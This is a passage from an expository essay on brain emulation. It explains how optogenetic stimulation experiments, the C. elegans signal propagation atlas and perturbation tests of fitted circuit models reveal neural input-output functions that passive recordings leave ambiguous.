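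Neuromodulators matter here because brains use them all the time. Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators with fixed connectivity*, state, citing four earlier papers, that neurons with equivalent activity but different channels respond to identical perturbations in highly variable and unpredictable ways. They add that changing the channels by a fixed rule that ignores each cell's state is therefore unreliable. An emulation whose neurons match the recorded activity but have the wrong channels could look normal until hunger or fear changed the simulated animal's neuromodulator levels.

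Their own simulations also provide the best evidence for the opposing view. They built 200 networks to control a four-legged gait, with conductances that varied up to fivefold, and added a controller that adjusts each cell's channels until the combined feedback reaches a target. The networks then switched reliably from gallop to trot without any change in their connections. If real neuromodulation works like this, the starting parameters matter much less, because the feedback corrects for them. But the emulation would then need the right feedback rule, and a recording of steady activity gives little information about a rule that acts mainly when something changes. Fyon and Guillaume Drion also co-wrote the paper on generating neurons from spike times, so the two papers are not independent.

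Real circuits may withstand disturbances that would disrupt many simulated circuits with the same normal activity. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly and differentially to extreme extracellular pH* reports that the crab's pyloric and heart rhythms both withstand extreme acidity and alkalinity, though they respond differently. A model that matched the crab's normal rhythm but failed in mild acid would be a poor model of the crab. Prinz and colleagues similarly suggested that requiring each model circuit to behave properly under several neuromodulators could shrink the set of acceptable circuits and narrow its parameter ranges.

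In the lobster simulations, almost every synapse could take almost any strength, but only 2.2% of all combinations gave a lobster-like rhythm, because a change in one parameter has to be offset by changes in others. If Haspel and colleagues measured each parameter's spread across worms and then drew the values independently, most of the simulated worms might not work. They would need to measure many parameters in each worm to learn which values occur together.

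## What stimulating neurons in living animals has shown

To find out which parameter values occur together in one animal, experimenters have to stimulate many of its neurons and record the rest. Optogenetics is the main tool for this. Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel won a Nobel Prize for it in October 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Nobel Prize-winning optogenetics revolutionized neuroscience* (2026). In the most systematic experiment so far, Randi, Sharma and colleagues stimulated neurons in the head of the worm *C. elegans* one at a time and recorded how the others responded (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023).

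### How such an experiment works

Randi and colleagues first gave every neuron in their worms a gene for a calcium indicator and genes for a protein system that purple light switches on. The two have to respond to different light, or the light used to record a neuron's activity would also stimulate it. The team imaged the worms with light far too dim to trigger the purple-sensitive proteins. In mice, *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex* (2025) used a light-sensitive protein that responds to redder light for the same reason. Each cell also needs both proteins so that experimenters can stimulate it and record its activity. *Bicistronic Expression of a High-Performance Calcium Indicator and Opsin for All-Optical Stimulation* (2023) therefore joins the two genes in a single stretch of DNA.

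The second step is to target neurons. In the worm, software located the neurons in each new three-dimensional image within milliseconds and picked one at random. Mirrors and an adjustable lens then steered a laser spot the size of a typical worm neuron onto it. The team used extra coloured markers to identify the cell afterwards. In mice, experimenters often first record how cells respond to pictures, then use those responses to choose targets.

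In the third step, Randi and colleagues delivered half a second of laser pulses every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes while imaging the whole head twice a second.

Finally, they compared the responses with recordings that contained no stimulation. Calcium signals rise and fall on their own, so a rise after one flash is weak evidence that the flash caused it. Suppose a neuron's signal typically changes by 0.2 units, up or down, in a control period, and rises by 0.1 on average after another cell is stimulated. Chance alone would produce an average rise that large about one time in 18 with 10 stimulations, and about one time in 1,300 with 40. Even a one-in-1,300 threshold is too loose for a whole worm's head, which has about 35,000 ordered pairs of neurons, because nearly 30 unconnected pairs would pass it by chance.

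### Electrodes, ordinary light and holograms

Optogenetics is not the only way to drive a neuron, and it comes in two quite different forms:

| Method | What it drives | Scale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired electrical recording | One chosen cell, through a pipette | A handful of cells | Slow, and the pipette disturbs the cell |
| One-photon light | Every light-sensitive cell the beam reaches | Up to thousands of cells | The experimenter doesn't know exactly which cells fired |
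| Two-photon holography | Chosen cell bodies | From one to a hundred or more at once | Spill onto neighbours, and heat |

Paired recording remains the standard for checking other methods because it is fast enough to show a single synapse acting. *Synaptic Connectivity to L2/3 of Primary Visual Cortex* (2022) excited cells with two-photon light while recording electrically from several possible receiving cells, and verified the connections it found against paired recordings.

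One-photon light is ordinary visible light, which activates cells all along its path. Experimenters can limit activation to one cell type by giving only that type the light-sensitive protein, and can also shape the beam. *Axially decoupled photo-stimulation and two photon readout (ADePT) for mapping functional connectivity* (Koh, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that projects patterns of light at one depth and images neurons at another. Even so, the method generally drives groups of cells.

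Two-photon light excites molecules mostly at the laser's focus, because a molecule has to absorb two photons at almost the same instant, which rarely happens elsewhere. In awake mice, *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) found that the response of 192 neurons halved when the laser spot was 8.2 micrometres off target sideways or 16.2 micrometres off target in depth. A cell body is roughly 15 micrometres across, so a neighbour directly above or below the target may also receive substantial stimulation.

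Stimulation can also accidentally activate a neighbouring neuron if its dendrites or axons (the thin branches that carry signals into and out of a cell) pass through the stimulated spot. Williams's *Infographic* describes light-sensitive proteins that prevent this by staying in the cell body.

Heat from the laser limits how many cells an experimenter can stimulate at once. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application* (2026), a review, describes one experiment that used about 12 milliwatts per cell. At that power, 50 cells would need 600 milliwatts, at least 30 times the 15 to 20 milliwatts that the bicistronic study used for imaging. Better light-sensitive proteins reduce the power each cell needs.

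Silencing a cell also changes the activity of its neighbours, because the cell stops influencing them. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, which recorded across the layers of monkey visual cortex, found that silencing some cells destabilised the responses of cells that the light did not target. It warns that experimenters who don't record during silencing usually assume that the network changes in the same way as the targeted cells.

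### The worm atlas

At one stimulation every 30 seconds, a 40-minute session allows about 80 stimulations. The worm's head has 188 neurons, so Randi and colleagues could not map any single worm completely. They pooled data from 113 worms and measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons at least once, 66% of all pairs in the head. They measured some pairs as many as 59 times.

The study scored each pair of neurons by the size of the second neuron's calcium change and how sharply the signal curved over time, comparing both with recordings made without stimulation. It counted a stimulation only if the targeted neuron responded. It classed pairs as functionally connected using a cutoff at which only about 5% of the pairs that passed would have done so without any stimulation. A separate test for the absence of a connection required evidence that the response lay within 1.2 standard deviations of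 the controls. Pairs that passed neither test stayed undecided.

By this standard, 1,310 pairs (6%) were functionally connected, of which about 65 are probably false positives. The true number is likely higher, because many pairs stayed undecided even though individual responses looked convincing. Drops in activity are also visible only in neurons that were already active, so the team treats its figure for inhibitory connections, 11%, as a lower bound.

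The atlas often matches earlier measurements. The preprint version, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022), lists examples such as the sensory neuron ASH exciting AVA, a neuron involved in backward movement. Other teams had already found this by stimulating ASH with light and recording AVA with either a pipette or calcium imaging.

These are total effects, both direct and indirect, and functionally connected neurons were on average 2.1 synaptic steps apart. Recovering the direct effects by inverting the matrix would be difficult because a third of the matrix is missing, and Randi and colleagues think the inversion might need cleaner signals than they had. Choosing the targets at random, however, kept hidden causes of activity from being correlated with the light, as the instrumental-variable method requires.

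The atlas also averages over worms, whose wiring and gene expression differ. An emulation built from these averages might not work, because the average of many working circuits need not be a working circuit, a problem the lobster simulations also raised.

### Signals that the wiring diagram misses

Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons further apart in the wiring. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs passed the test for having no functional connection.

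Synapse counts describe only direct links, so the team built a model of the worm's network to predict responses that also included indirect routes. The model took connection strengths from the connectome and signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression, and it used common assumptions about timing. The team then stimulated each model neuron in turn. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the model's $R^2$ was below zero, meaning it predicted response sizes worse than guessing the average for every pair would have. Agreement improved when the team fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements without allowing any new connections, but it remained poor.

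Part of the gap between the wiring model and the measured responses comes from signals that travel outside synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides and some other transmitters from packets called dense-core vesicles, and these chemicals diffuse to cells that have no contact with the sender. The team repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*, which disrupts this release. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring model somewhat better than those of normal worms.

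The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has few outgoing synapses, all weak. The model therefore predicted no response in the neurons URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly to RID stimulation in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in mutants. The three neurons also carry receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps and rely on single synaptic contacts that appear in only one of the four connectomes the team consulted.

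Across the whole atlas, 53 pairs of neurons were functionally connected in normal worms but met the test for no connection in mutants. Some signals that depend on dense-core vesicles arrived in less than a second, and the 53 pairs had timescales similar to those of functional connections in general. Someone modelling the worm therefore can't treat neuropeptides only as slow modulators of how neurons respond.

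It is less clear how much of the worm's signalling works this way. The 53 pairs are about 4% of the connected pairs, but this is a lower bound because the search misses pairs that communicate by both routes. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) mapped possible peptide links from gene expression and found a very dense network, although a matching transmitter and receptor don't prove that a signal passes.

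Later work by the same laboratory suggests that the 2023 wiring model was also partly at fault. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025), a new model trained on part of the atlas and restricted to the worm's real wiring predicted the remaining responses, including many between neurons that share no synapse. Models with scrambled wiring or no wiring restriction did poorly. Andrew Leifer, the laboratory's head, concluded that most signalling runs along the wires. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, added that wireless signalling may still be very important for any individual connection, and that differences between animals could hide some of it.

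The worm's wiring and signalling maps still differ in their overall organisation. *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* found that groups of neurons that signal to one another don't match groups that are wired together. According to The Transmitter's article, the only exception is the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ.

### Predicting undisturbed activity from stimulation

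Randi and colleagues also tested whether responses to stimulation could predict the correlations between neurons in unstimulated worms. For each connected pair, they fitted a kernel, a curve that converts the first neuron's activity over time into the second's. They used these kernels to simulate how activity spreads from a few starting neurons, and compared the simulated correlations with real ones. The kernels predicted the real correlations best, followed by the wiring model, while synapse counts predicted them poorly.

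The best result came from stimulating one set of six neurons. The team chose that set because it worked best, so some of the advantage may come from the selection. Matching correlations is also a fairly weak test of a causal map. Still, the result shows that stimulation captured something about natural activity that synapse counts leave out.

The team did not try to derive the atlas from passive recordings, but its control conditions suggest why that would be hard. Under the dim light of the stimulation experiments, the worms showed very little spontaneous activity, so there was almost nothing to correlate. To get enough activity for the comparison, the team used light about seven times as bright on worms without the purple-sensitive proteins. The whole population then showed slow, stereotyped oscillations. This activity varies in only a few directions, so it has the same problem as correlated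 inputs.

### The response curve of a neuron in a mouse

The atlas shows how strongly one neuron affects another, but an input-output function also includes the curve that turns a cell's total input into its output. Passively recording a cell's responses to pictures doesn't determine the shape of this curve, because the experimenter sees the output but doesn't know how much input the cell received from each picture.

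Suppose a neuron fires at 2, 4 and 8 spikes per second in response to a faint, a medium and a strong picture. In one explanation, the pictures deliver 1, 2 and 3 units of input, and the cell's output doubles with each unit. In the other, they deliver 2, 4 and 8 units, and output is proportional to input. No number of repetitions of the pictures can tell these apart. A fixed extra push of half a unit can:

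| Picture | Output without push | Extra output if the curve doubles | Extra output if the curve is straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 4 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Strong | 8 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

*Cellular-resolution optogenetics reveals attenuation-by-suppression in visual cortical neurons* (LaFosse and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this design in awake mice. The team used two-photon light to deliver the same input to the bodies of excitatory cells in visual cortex, while visual stimuli raised or lowered the cells' activity. If $f$ is the response curve, $u$ the input the cell already has and $\delta$ the push from the light, the extra response is

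$$f(u+\delta) - f(u) \approx \delta\, f'(u)$$

The push is the same every time, so differences in the extra response reflect differences in the curve's slope. Adding up the slopes gives the shape of the whole curve, except for the units of input, which still can't be separated from the gain.

When visual stimuli excited a cell above its resting activity, its response to optogenetic stimulation hardly changed, so its input-output curve is close to a straight line above rest. When visual stimuli suppressed the cell, that response became much smaller. The preprint *Single-cell optogenetics reveals attenuation-by-suppression in visual cortical neurons* calls this shape "supralinear-to-linear" because the curve steepens as it rises towards the resting point and then straightens. Earlier studies, in brain slices or anaesthetised animals, had found a sharp threshold, a power law or strong saturation.

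The curve $f(u) = \ln(1+e^u)$ has a similar shape, and invented numbers can illustrate the effect. If the cell rests at $u=2$, an extra input of 0.5 adds 0.45 to its output. The same input adds 0.49 if the cell is excited to $u=4$, but only 0.07 if it is suppressed to $u=-2$. A suppressed cell therefore responds little to other inputs, which LaFosse and colleagues think lets the cortex filter out some signals while leaving others unchanged. An emulation that used a straight line with a sharp threshold would get this filtering wrong.

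The method measures only the last stage of the cell's processing. Most real inputs arrive on the dendrites, where they can interact before they reach the cell body, and the light bypassed this dendritic stage.

Experiments that stimulate many cells at once measure how a whole circuit adds its inputs. *Feedforward Inhibition Allows Input Summation to Vary in Recurrent Cortical Networks* (Histed, 2018) reports that when one-photon light raised the firing of excitatory cells in mouse visual cortex by up to about 10 spikes per second, the response to a picture stayed nearly the same size. In ferrets, Wang, Palmigiano and colleagues combined pictures with patterned light on groups of cells and found that the responses to the two added linearly at low firing rates but less than linearly at high ones. The ferret result is compatible with the curve that LaFosse and colleagues found, because inhibition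 from the surrounding network can limit a cell's firing even if the cell's own response curve is straight. The animals and methods also differed.

### Stimulating across brain areas

Holographic experiments have also grown in scale. Mardinly (2018) used holograms to drive up to 50 neurons at once in living mice, with millisecond precision. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a cellular resolution two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2023), Abdeladim, Shin and colleagues used a mesoscope, a microscope with a field wide enough to cover several brain areas, to evoke sequences of activity in one area and record the effects in several others. By August 2026, a paper in *Nature Neuroscience* had described a two-photon holographic mesoscope. The Transmitter's *Holographic mesoscope reads, writes from different cortical regions simultaneously* (2026) reports that it stimulated about 150 neurons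 in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, while recording six regions of the mouse visual cortex.

Passive recordings are especially ambiguous about how brain areas influence each other, because most visual areas send signals in both directions. One experiment in the 2026 review of two-photon methods separated the directions by stimulating neurons in a higher visual area called LM and recording in V1. V1 activity fell where the LM and V1 cells responded to the same part of the visual scene, and rose where they responded to slightly different parts.

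Separating the individual effects of 150 neurons would require stimulating them in at least 150 independent patterns, and probably many more because of noise. The mesoscope makes such experiments possible between brain areas.

### What stimulation leaves open

Most of these experiments measure the average effect of one neuron, or one fixed group, on another. If a neuron fires only when cells A and B are active together, an atlas built by stimulating one cell at a time would miss both connections. Randi and colleagues say that detecting such interactions requires stimulating several neurons at once.

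The number of neurons stimulated can even reverse the effect on other cells. In the 2025 study of inhibitory connectivity, researchers stimulated groups of mouse V1 neurons that preferred the same orientation of a visual pattern, with no picture on the screen. Depending on the size of the group, the untargeted cells' activity shifted towards that orientation or away from it. If the circuit just added up its inputs, a larger group would have a larger effect in the same direction. Measurements from small groups therefore can't be scaled up to predict the effects of large ones.

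Strong stimulation can also push a circuit into states it never reaches on its own. Randi and colleagues chose pulses that evoked calcium responses about as large as those evoked by odours. Driving dozens of cortical cells within the same few milliseconds is harder to justify, since the cells may never fire together naturally. Such data could help to fit a nonlinear model across a wide range of activity, but may mislead someone who treats them as the circuit's everyday behaviour. Weaker stimulation is more natural, but the responses are harder to distinguish from noise.

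Calcium signals are also too slow to show the order of events. With one image every half second, the worm recordings could not distinguish a direct effect from one that passed through another cell. Faster methods are improving. *Optimized two-photon microscopy enables voltage imaging at multiple depths* (Makin, 2026) describes a microscope that images voltage in two layers of mouse cortex at once. It showed that the deeper layer became active first after a touch to the whiskers. *Neuropixels Opto Probe Rewrites Brain Data* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that the Neuropixels Opto probe combines electrical recording with light stimulation on a single shank.

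The same stimulation can also have different effects at different times. In the worm, downstream neurons responded to some stimulations of the same cell but not others, and their responses varied in size, timing and sign. Some of this variation came from differences in how strongly the stimulated cell responded, but kernels, which correct for that, still varied across trials and animals. Randi and colleagues suggest that the remaining variation comes from the animals' state and recent history, as well as differences in wiring and gene expression.

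Averaging can hide such changes completely. If a neuron excites its target by 0.4 when the worm is hungry and inhibits it by 0.4 when the worm is fed, the average over equal numbers of hungry and fed worms is zero, and an emulation built on that average would be wrong in both states. The worms in the atlas were also unusual in ways that could affect the results. The team held them still with a paralysing drug and tiny plastic beads. Even when free to move, worms of this strain averaged 0.02 millimetres per second after the treatment that switches on the light-sensitive proteins, compared with 0.15 for normal worms.

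Leifer told The Transmitter that his group would like to induce a state such as hunger or arousal and observe how the signalling changes. To compare states within one animal, the group would have to stimulate the same neurons in each state, and at 80 stimulations per session it could study only a small part of the network.

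## Models fitted to recordings and then tested on perturbations they never saw

At 80 stimulations a session, no laboratory will stimulate every neuron of a brain in every state, so an emulation must predict the effects of untried perturbations. Modellers can test this ability by fitting a model only to recordings of ordinary activity, perturbing it in the same way that experimenters perturbed the animal, and comparing the two responses. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) call this a perturbation test in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*.

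A model can predict held-out recordings of ordinary activity very well and still fail on perturbations, because such recordings rarely expose mistakes about inputs that rise and fall together.

### Two areas that always switch on together

Sourmpis and colleagues start with a case small enough to work out by hand. Two brain areas, A and B, are either both active or both silent on each trial of an experiment. In the feedforward explanation, an outside input switches A on with probability $p_0$, and A always switches B on. In the recurrent explanation, A and B each have their own outside input, which arrives with probability $p_1$, and whichever area switches on also switches on the other. Both areas are then silent only when both inputs are absent, so the two explanations agree if

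$$p_1 = 1 - \sqrt{1 - p_0}$$

With $p_0 = 0.5$, $p_1$ is 0.29:

| Condition | Feedforward | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, both areas active | 50% | 50% |
| Undisturbed, only one area active | 0% | 0% |
| B silenced, A active | 50% | 29% |
| A silenced, B active | 0% | 29% |

Endless undisturbed trials can't distinguish the explanations, but silencing either area can.

Real recordings contain more information than this, such as the timing of individual spikes. The team therefore recreated the problem with simulated spiking neurons, 250 in each area. B sent connections back to A in only one of the two circuits. They adjusted both circuits until each neuron's average activity was almost the same in both, and a stimulus activated both areas on about half the trials.

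They then recorded all 500 neurons for 2,000 trials and fitted two kinds of network to half of the trials. In the standard kind, which is common in neuroscience, any neuron can excite or inhibit any other, and each neuron has a smooth S-shaped response. The constrained kind had four extra features:

- Its neurons fire spikes.
- Each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, a rule known as Dale's law.
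- Inhibitory neurons connect only to neurons in their own area, as they mostly do in the cortex.
- The fitting procedure penalises connections between areas, which keeps them sparse.

Neither kind had any built-in information about whether B connects back to A.

To imitate optogenetics, the team injected current into B's excitatory neurons, which activates the area, or into its inhibitory neurons, which silences it. They measured how far A's activity in each fitted network was from A's activity in the true circuit. Lower is better, and they treat a distance above 0.5 as a major failure. Each cell below gives the result for the feedforward circuit, then the recurrent one:

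| Fitted network | Undisturbed trials | B perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.16, 0.17 | 1.15, 1.22 |
| Constrained | 0.19, 0.18 | 0.25, 0.28 |
| Constrained, without Dale's law | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.86, 2.21 |
| Constrained, without local inhibition | 0.20, 0.18 | 0.54, 1.19 |
| Constrained, without sparse connections | 0.20, 0.19 | 1.37, 0.19 |
| Constrained, without spikes | 0.17, 0.18 | 0.19, 0.46 |

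The standard network fitted undisturbed trials slightly better than the constrained one, so choosing by that score would have selected the wrong network. When the team silenced B in the standard networks, A responded on every trial. In the true circuits, silencing B changed A's response rate by 0 and −3 percentage points. Across all perturbations, the average error in the predicted change was 48.5 points for the standard networks and 7 for the constrained ones.

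Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement. Spikes and sparse connections made no significant difference. The 1.37 in the table could be chance, because its margin of error is ±1.42.

Correlated inputs can explain why these two constraints matter. B's excitatory and inhibitory neurons are active on the same trials, so it is hard to tell from undisturbed trials which of them drive A. Suppose that only the excitatory neurons drive A, with weight 1, but the fitted network gives both groups a weight of 0.5. Its predictions are correct whenever the two groups are equally active. If light raises the inhibitory neurons to 3 units and silences the excitatory ones, the true drive to A is 0, but the fitted network gives 1.5. In the constrained network, B's inhibitory neurons can't connect to A, so this error can't occur.

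The constraints worked because they matched the perturbation, which targeted one cell type in one area. The team suggests that spikes might matter more for perturbations with precise timing.

The result falls slightly short of showing that recording every neuron is not enough, because the fitting procedure used each neuron's average response and each area's average activity on single trials, but not finer details such as whether a spike in one cell tends to follow a spike in another. A method that used those details might have distinguished the circuits without any perturbation.

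### The same test in mice

The ranking was the same in mice, but the gap was much smaller. The data came from a 2021 experiment in which thirsty mice felt a whisker move, waited a second for a tone, and then licked a spout for water. The experimenters recorded 6,182 cells in 12 brain areas across 18 mice. Sourmpis and colleagues modeled six of these areas and matched each of 1,500 model neurons to its own recorded cell. They also trained the model to reproduce the mouse's jaw movements.

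In separate sessions, the experimenters had silenced one area at a time, during the whisker movement, the delay or the response. They recorded only behaviour in those sessions, so the models were tested on predicting the change in how often the mouse licked. The standard network was off by 21 percentage points on average and the constrained network by 16, a statistically significant difference. If silencing an area cut licking from 70% of trials to 40%, a typical wrong prediction by the constrained network would be 24% or 56%.

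The standard network again fitted the undisturbed recordings better, with a distance of 0.62 against 0.76 for the constrained network. Dale's law and local inhibition again explained most of the improvement under perturbation. The constrained network accurately predicted the effects of silencing the primary whisker area and two motor areas that control licking, but it underestimated the effects of silencing the other three areas.

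The test wasn't completely blind, because the team fitted at least one parameter, the strength of the simulated light, to the licking data from the perturbation experiments. The model also combined cells from many mice into a circuit that no single mouse has. Predicting how often a mouse licks is much easier than predicting how 1,500 neurons respond, which is closer to what an emulation would have to do.

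### Predicting stimulation from a resting monkey

The effects of some perturbations can be predicted from passive recordings alone. The clearest demonstration is *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* (Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues, 2024), a study of two macaques. Each monkey had a grid of 96 electrodes in a 4-by-4-millimetre patch of prefrontal cortex. The team first recorded activity while the monkeys sat awake in the dark. They then passed a weak current through one electrode for 120 milliseconds and compared activity at every other electrode in the 200 milliseconds before the pulse with the 200 milliseconds after it.

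To make predictions from the resting data, they used convergent cross-mapping, which relies on causes leaving traces in their effects. If the neurons at electrode X drive those at electrode Y, then Y's recent history contains information about X. To estimate X's current activity, one can find earlier moments when Y's last few values resembled its current ones and use X's activity at those moments. If the estimate is good, X probably influences Y. If X doesn't depend on Y, estimating Y from X should work poorly. The team calls the resulting measure causal flow and tests its significance against artificial recordings that keep the overall dynamics but break the causal links.

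In both monkeys, electrodes with significant causal flow from the stimulated site responded more strongly to stimulation than the others did. Electrodes closer to that site tend to have both stronger causal flow and stronger responses, but the relationship held after the team removed the effect of distance. Five rival measures, including several versions of Granger causality (which tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another), did much worse, and none gave consistent results in the two monkeys.

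The team also tested the method on simulated networks with known wiring. Causal flow had a correlation of 0.50 with the true effects of stimulation, compared with 0.32 for the best Granger measure. A correlation of 0.50 accounts for a quarter of the variation, which is enough to help choose where to stimulate but far too little for an emulation.

The successful predictions were for clusters of neurons, because each electrode recorded the combined spikes of the cells near its tip and the current drove a group of cells. The study also measured only the size of the change in the distribution of spike counts, not whether activity had gone up or down. It therefore shows that a resting recording can indicate which sites will react most strongly to stimulation. It doesn't show that such a recording can reveal the input-output function of any neuron, or even whether one site excites or inhibits another.

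Nejatbakhsh and colleagues also cite another team's work inferring connections between individual hippocampal neurons from the relative timing of their spikes. Optogenetic stimulation in living animals confirmed the method. Fast, strong connections are probably the easiest to find this way, because a spike in one cell is followed almost immediately by a spike in the other.

These results are consistent with the argument about hidden neurons. The shared-input and direct circuits described earlier produce statistically identical recordings, so convergent cross-mapping would have to give the same answer for both. The method can succeed when real circuits do not have this ambiguity. In the team's simulations, shared noise reduced its accuracy only when the noise was stronger than the signal. The team needed the stimulation data to find out whether shared noise in the prefrontal cortex was weak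 enough for the method to work, and to show that causal flow was better than its five rivals.

### Perturbing the fitted model

If a model fitted to passive data can stand in for the brain, an experimenter could perturb the model and leave the brain alone. Luo, Peng and colleagues, in *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain*, did this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. They divided the cortex into 360 regions and trained a separate network for each of 800 people to predict the next brain image from the previous three. They then raised the input for one region by a small amount, $\Delta$, and recorded how the network's prediction for every other region changed. The estimated effect of region $i$ is the average change over all moments in the recording:

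$$\text{effect of region } i = \big\langle f(x_t + \Delta\, e_i) - f(x_t) \big\rangle_t$$

Here $f$ is the trained network, $x_t$ is the brain's activity at time $t$, and $e_i$ is 1 for region $i$ and 0 for the others. The formula leaves out the two earlier images for brevity.

If the network is linear, so that $f(x) = Ax$, the formula gives $\Delta$ times the $i$th column of $A$. The fit had already found these weights, so the perturbation adds no information. For a nonlinear network, the formula gives the average slope of the fitted function, and Luo and colleagues describe the procedure as calculating the network's Jacobian.

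In the shared-input circuit from earlier, a network trained on unlimited recordings of A and B will learn a weight of 0.5 from A to B. Raising A by one unit in the model then raises B by 0.5, but doing the same in the real circuit does not change B. More generally, if two brains produce the same passive recordings, the same fitting procedure will predict the same perturbation effects for both, even if the real effects would differ.

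A simulated perturbation may also move the model into a state the recordings never covered, where its prediction depends mostly on its architecture and training.

Luo and colleagues validated the method in two ways. In simulated networks with known connections, the virtual effects had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. But the team recorded every unit, and each unit received independent noise. These are close to the conditions under which passive recording works well anyway.

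The second check compared the virtual effects with real ones, using a database of recordings from 613 epilepsy patients whose doctors had stimulated the brain through implanted electrodes. The virtual effects had a correlation of 0.33 with the measured responses, compared with 0.20 for plain correlations between regions in the fMRI data. So the fitted networks contained some information about causes that plain correlations missed. However, the virtual effects account for only about 11% of the variation in the measured ones. The two datasets came from different people and different kinds of measurement, which probably lowered the correlation, while distance between regions may explain part of the correlation. Each region also contains millions of neurons, so this comparison doesn't test models of single neurons.

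The virtual effects were highly consistent when the team retrained a person's network from a different random starting point. That shows the method is reliable, but two networks trained on the same recording would share any error that came from a hidden cause.

Virtual perturbation could still help experimenters decide what to stimulate. Sourmpis and colleagues show that for a small enough push, the change in an animal's movement is approximately

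$$\Delta Y \approx \sum_{i,t} \frac{dY}{du_i^t}\,\Delta u_i^t$$

where $Y$ is the total movement, $u_i^t$ is the input to neuron $i$ at time $t$, and the derivatives are the circuit's gradients. Measuring these gradients in a living mouse would take dozens of trials for each group of neurons and each moment, but a computer can calculate them quickly in a fitted network. When the team targeted the 20 neurons with the highest gradients, the simulated jaw moved more, and when they targeted the 20 with the lowest it moved less. They propose using this to choose targets in real time during an experiment. So far they have tested the idea only with a fitted network standing in for the mouse.

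### Putting the stimulation into the fit

The alternative is to fit the model to stimulation data from the start, then test it on stimulations it hasn't seen. Tolle and colleagues do this with models in which a few hidden variables generate the recorded activity. Their equation for the hidden variables is

$$x_{t+1} = m_t \odot g(x_t) + B u_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$x_t$ holds the hidden variables, $g$ is the rule by which they evolve, $u_t$ is the stimulation, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. $B$ specifies which variables each stimulation site reaches, and the model learns it from the data. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for any variable that the stimulation currently reaches and 1 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The stimulation is therefore a hard intervention, meaning that a variable's value doesn't depend on the past while stimulation reaches it.

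Passive data leave the hidden variables mixed together, but interventions can separate them. Suppose the true variables are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a rival model uses $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. Both models can fit undisturbed activity perfectly. If an experimenter then stimulates $x_1$ so that it no longer depends on the past, $x_2$ keeps its usual rule in the true model. In the rival model, both variables lose part of their dependence on the past, because each contains some of $x_1$. The equation allows a variable to lose all of its dependence or none of it, so the rival model doesn't fit the activity under stimulation.

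For this to work on every variable, each pair of variables needs a stimulation pattern that reaches only one of them. An experimenter who could target any set of variables, which is much more control than real experimenters have, would need only four patterns for 12 variables, since four patterns allow 16 different combinations of "reached" and "not reached".

The model must also be able to represent the rules that the hidden variables follow. The team simulated three theories of how the brain makes decisions, which can produce indistinguishable activity. In the first, activity decays to a resting point; in the second, the brain adds up evidence along a line; and in the third, activity falls into one of two wells, each standing for a choice. Linear models trained on stimulation data recovered the first two but merged the third's two wells into one. Nonlinear models recovered all three.

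In simulations, the nonlinear models recovered the variables with close to chance accuracy without interventions, and almost perfectly with about 600 interventions. Varying the strength of the pulses helped more than varying their timing, though both helped. Training on pulses of one strength at regular intervals, which is typical of real experiments, worked worst.

The team compared two ways of scoring a model. Reconstruction accuracy measures how well a model reproduces a recording when given all of it, and rollout accuracy measures how well it predicts what happens next from the starting state alone. Reconstruction accuracy stayed near its maximum even when the recovered variables were wrong, while rollout accuracy closely tracked their accuracy. A high reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right dynamics.

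Tolle and colleagues then applied the models to macaque recordings from the study by Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (Amin Nejatbakhsh is an author of both papers). They used 685 stimulation trials at 12 sites and 686 trials without stimulation. On held-out trials, the nonlinear model predicted activity better than the linear one, and the gap in rollout accuracy was largest on stimulation trials. The stimulation sites in the held-out trials also appeared in the training data.

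A harder test used a recording from one epilepsy patient with 99 recording channels and 50 stimulation sites. The team left one site out of the training data and estimated its effect on the hidden variables from its position in the brain. For the 10 trials at this site, the rollout accuracy (the correlation between predicted and recorded activity) was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one.

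An accuracy of 0.71 at a new site is impressive, but the site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training. The theorem doesn't cover new sites, and the team presents the result as a proof of concept. Both models were trained on stimulation data, so the comparison in real brains shows the benefit of a nonlinear model. The evidence that stimulation itself helps comes from the simulations.

The theorem also requires hard interventions, which replace a variable's existing inputs, whereas an electrode's current probably adds to a neuron's inputs. In simulations, though, recovery was partly robust to softer interventions. The macaque model summarises 96 electrodes with 12 hidden variables that aren't neurons, so even perfect recovery would give only the dynamics of those summaries, which many different sets of neuron-level functions could produce.

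### Foundation models and the difference between predicting and explaining

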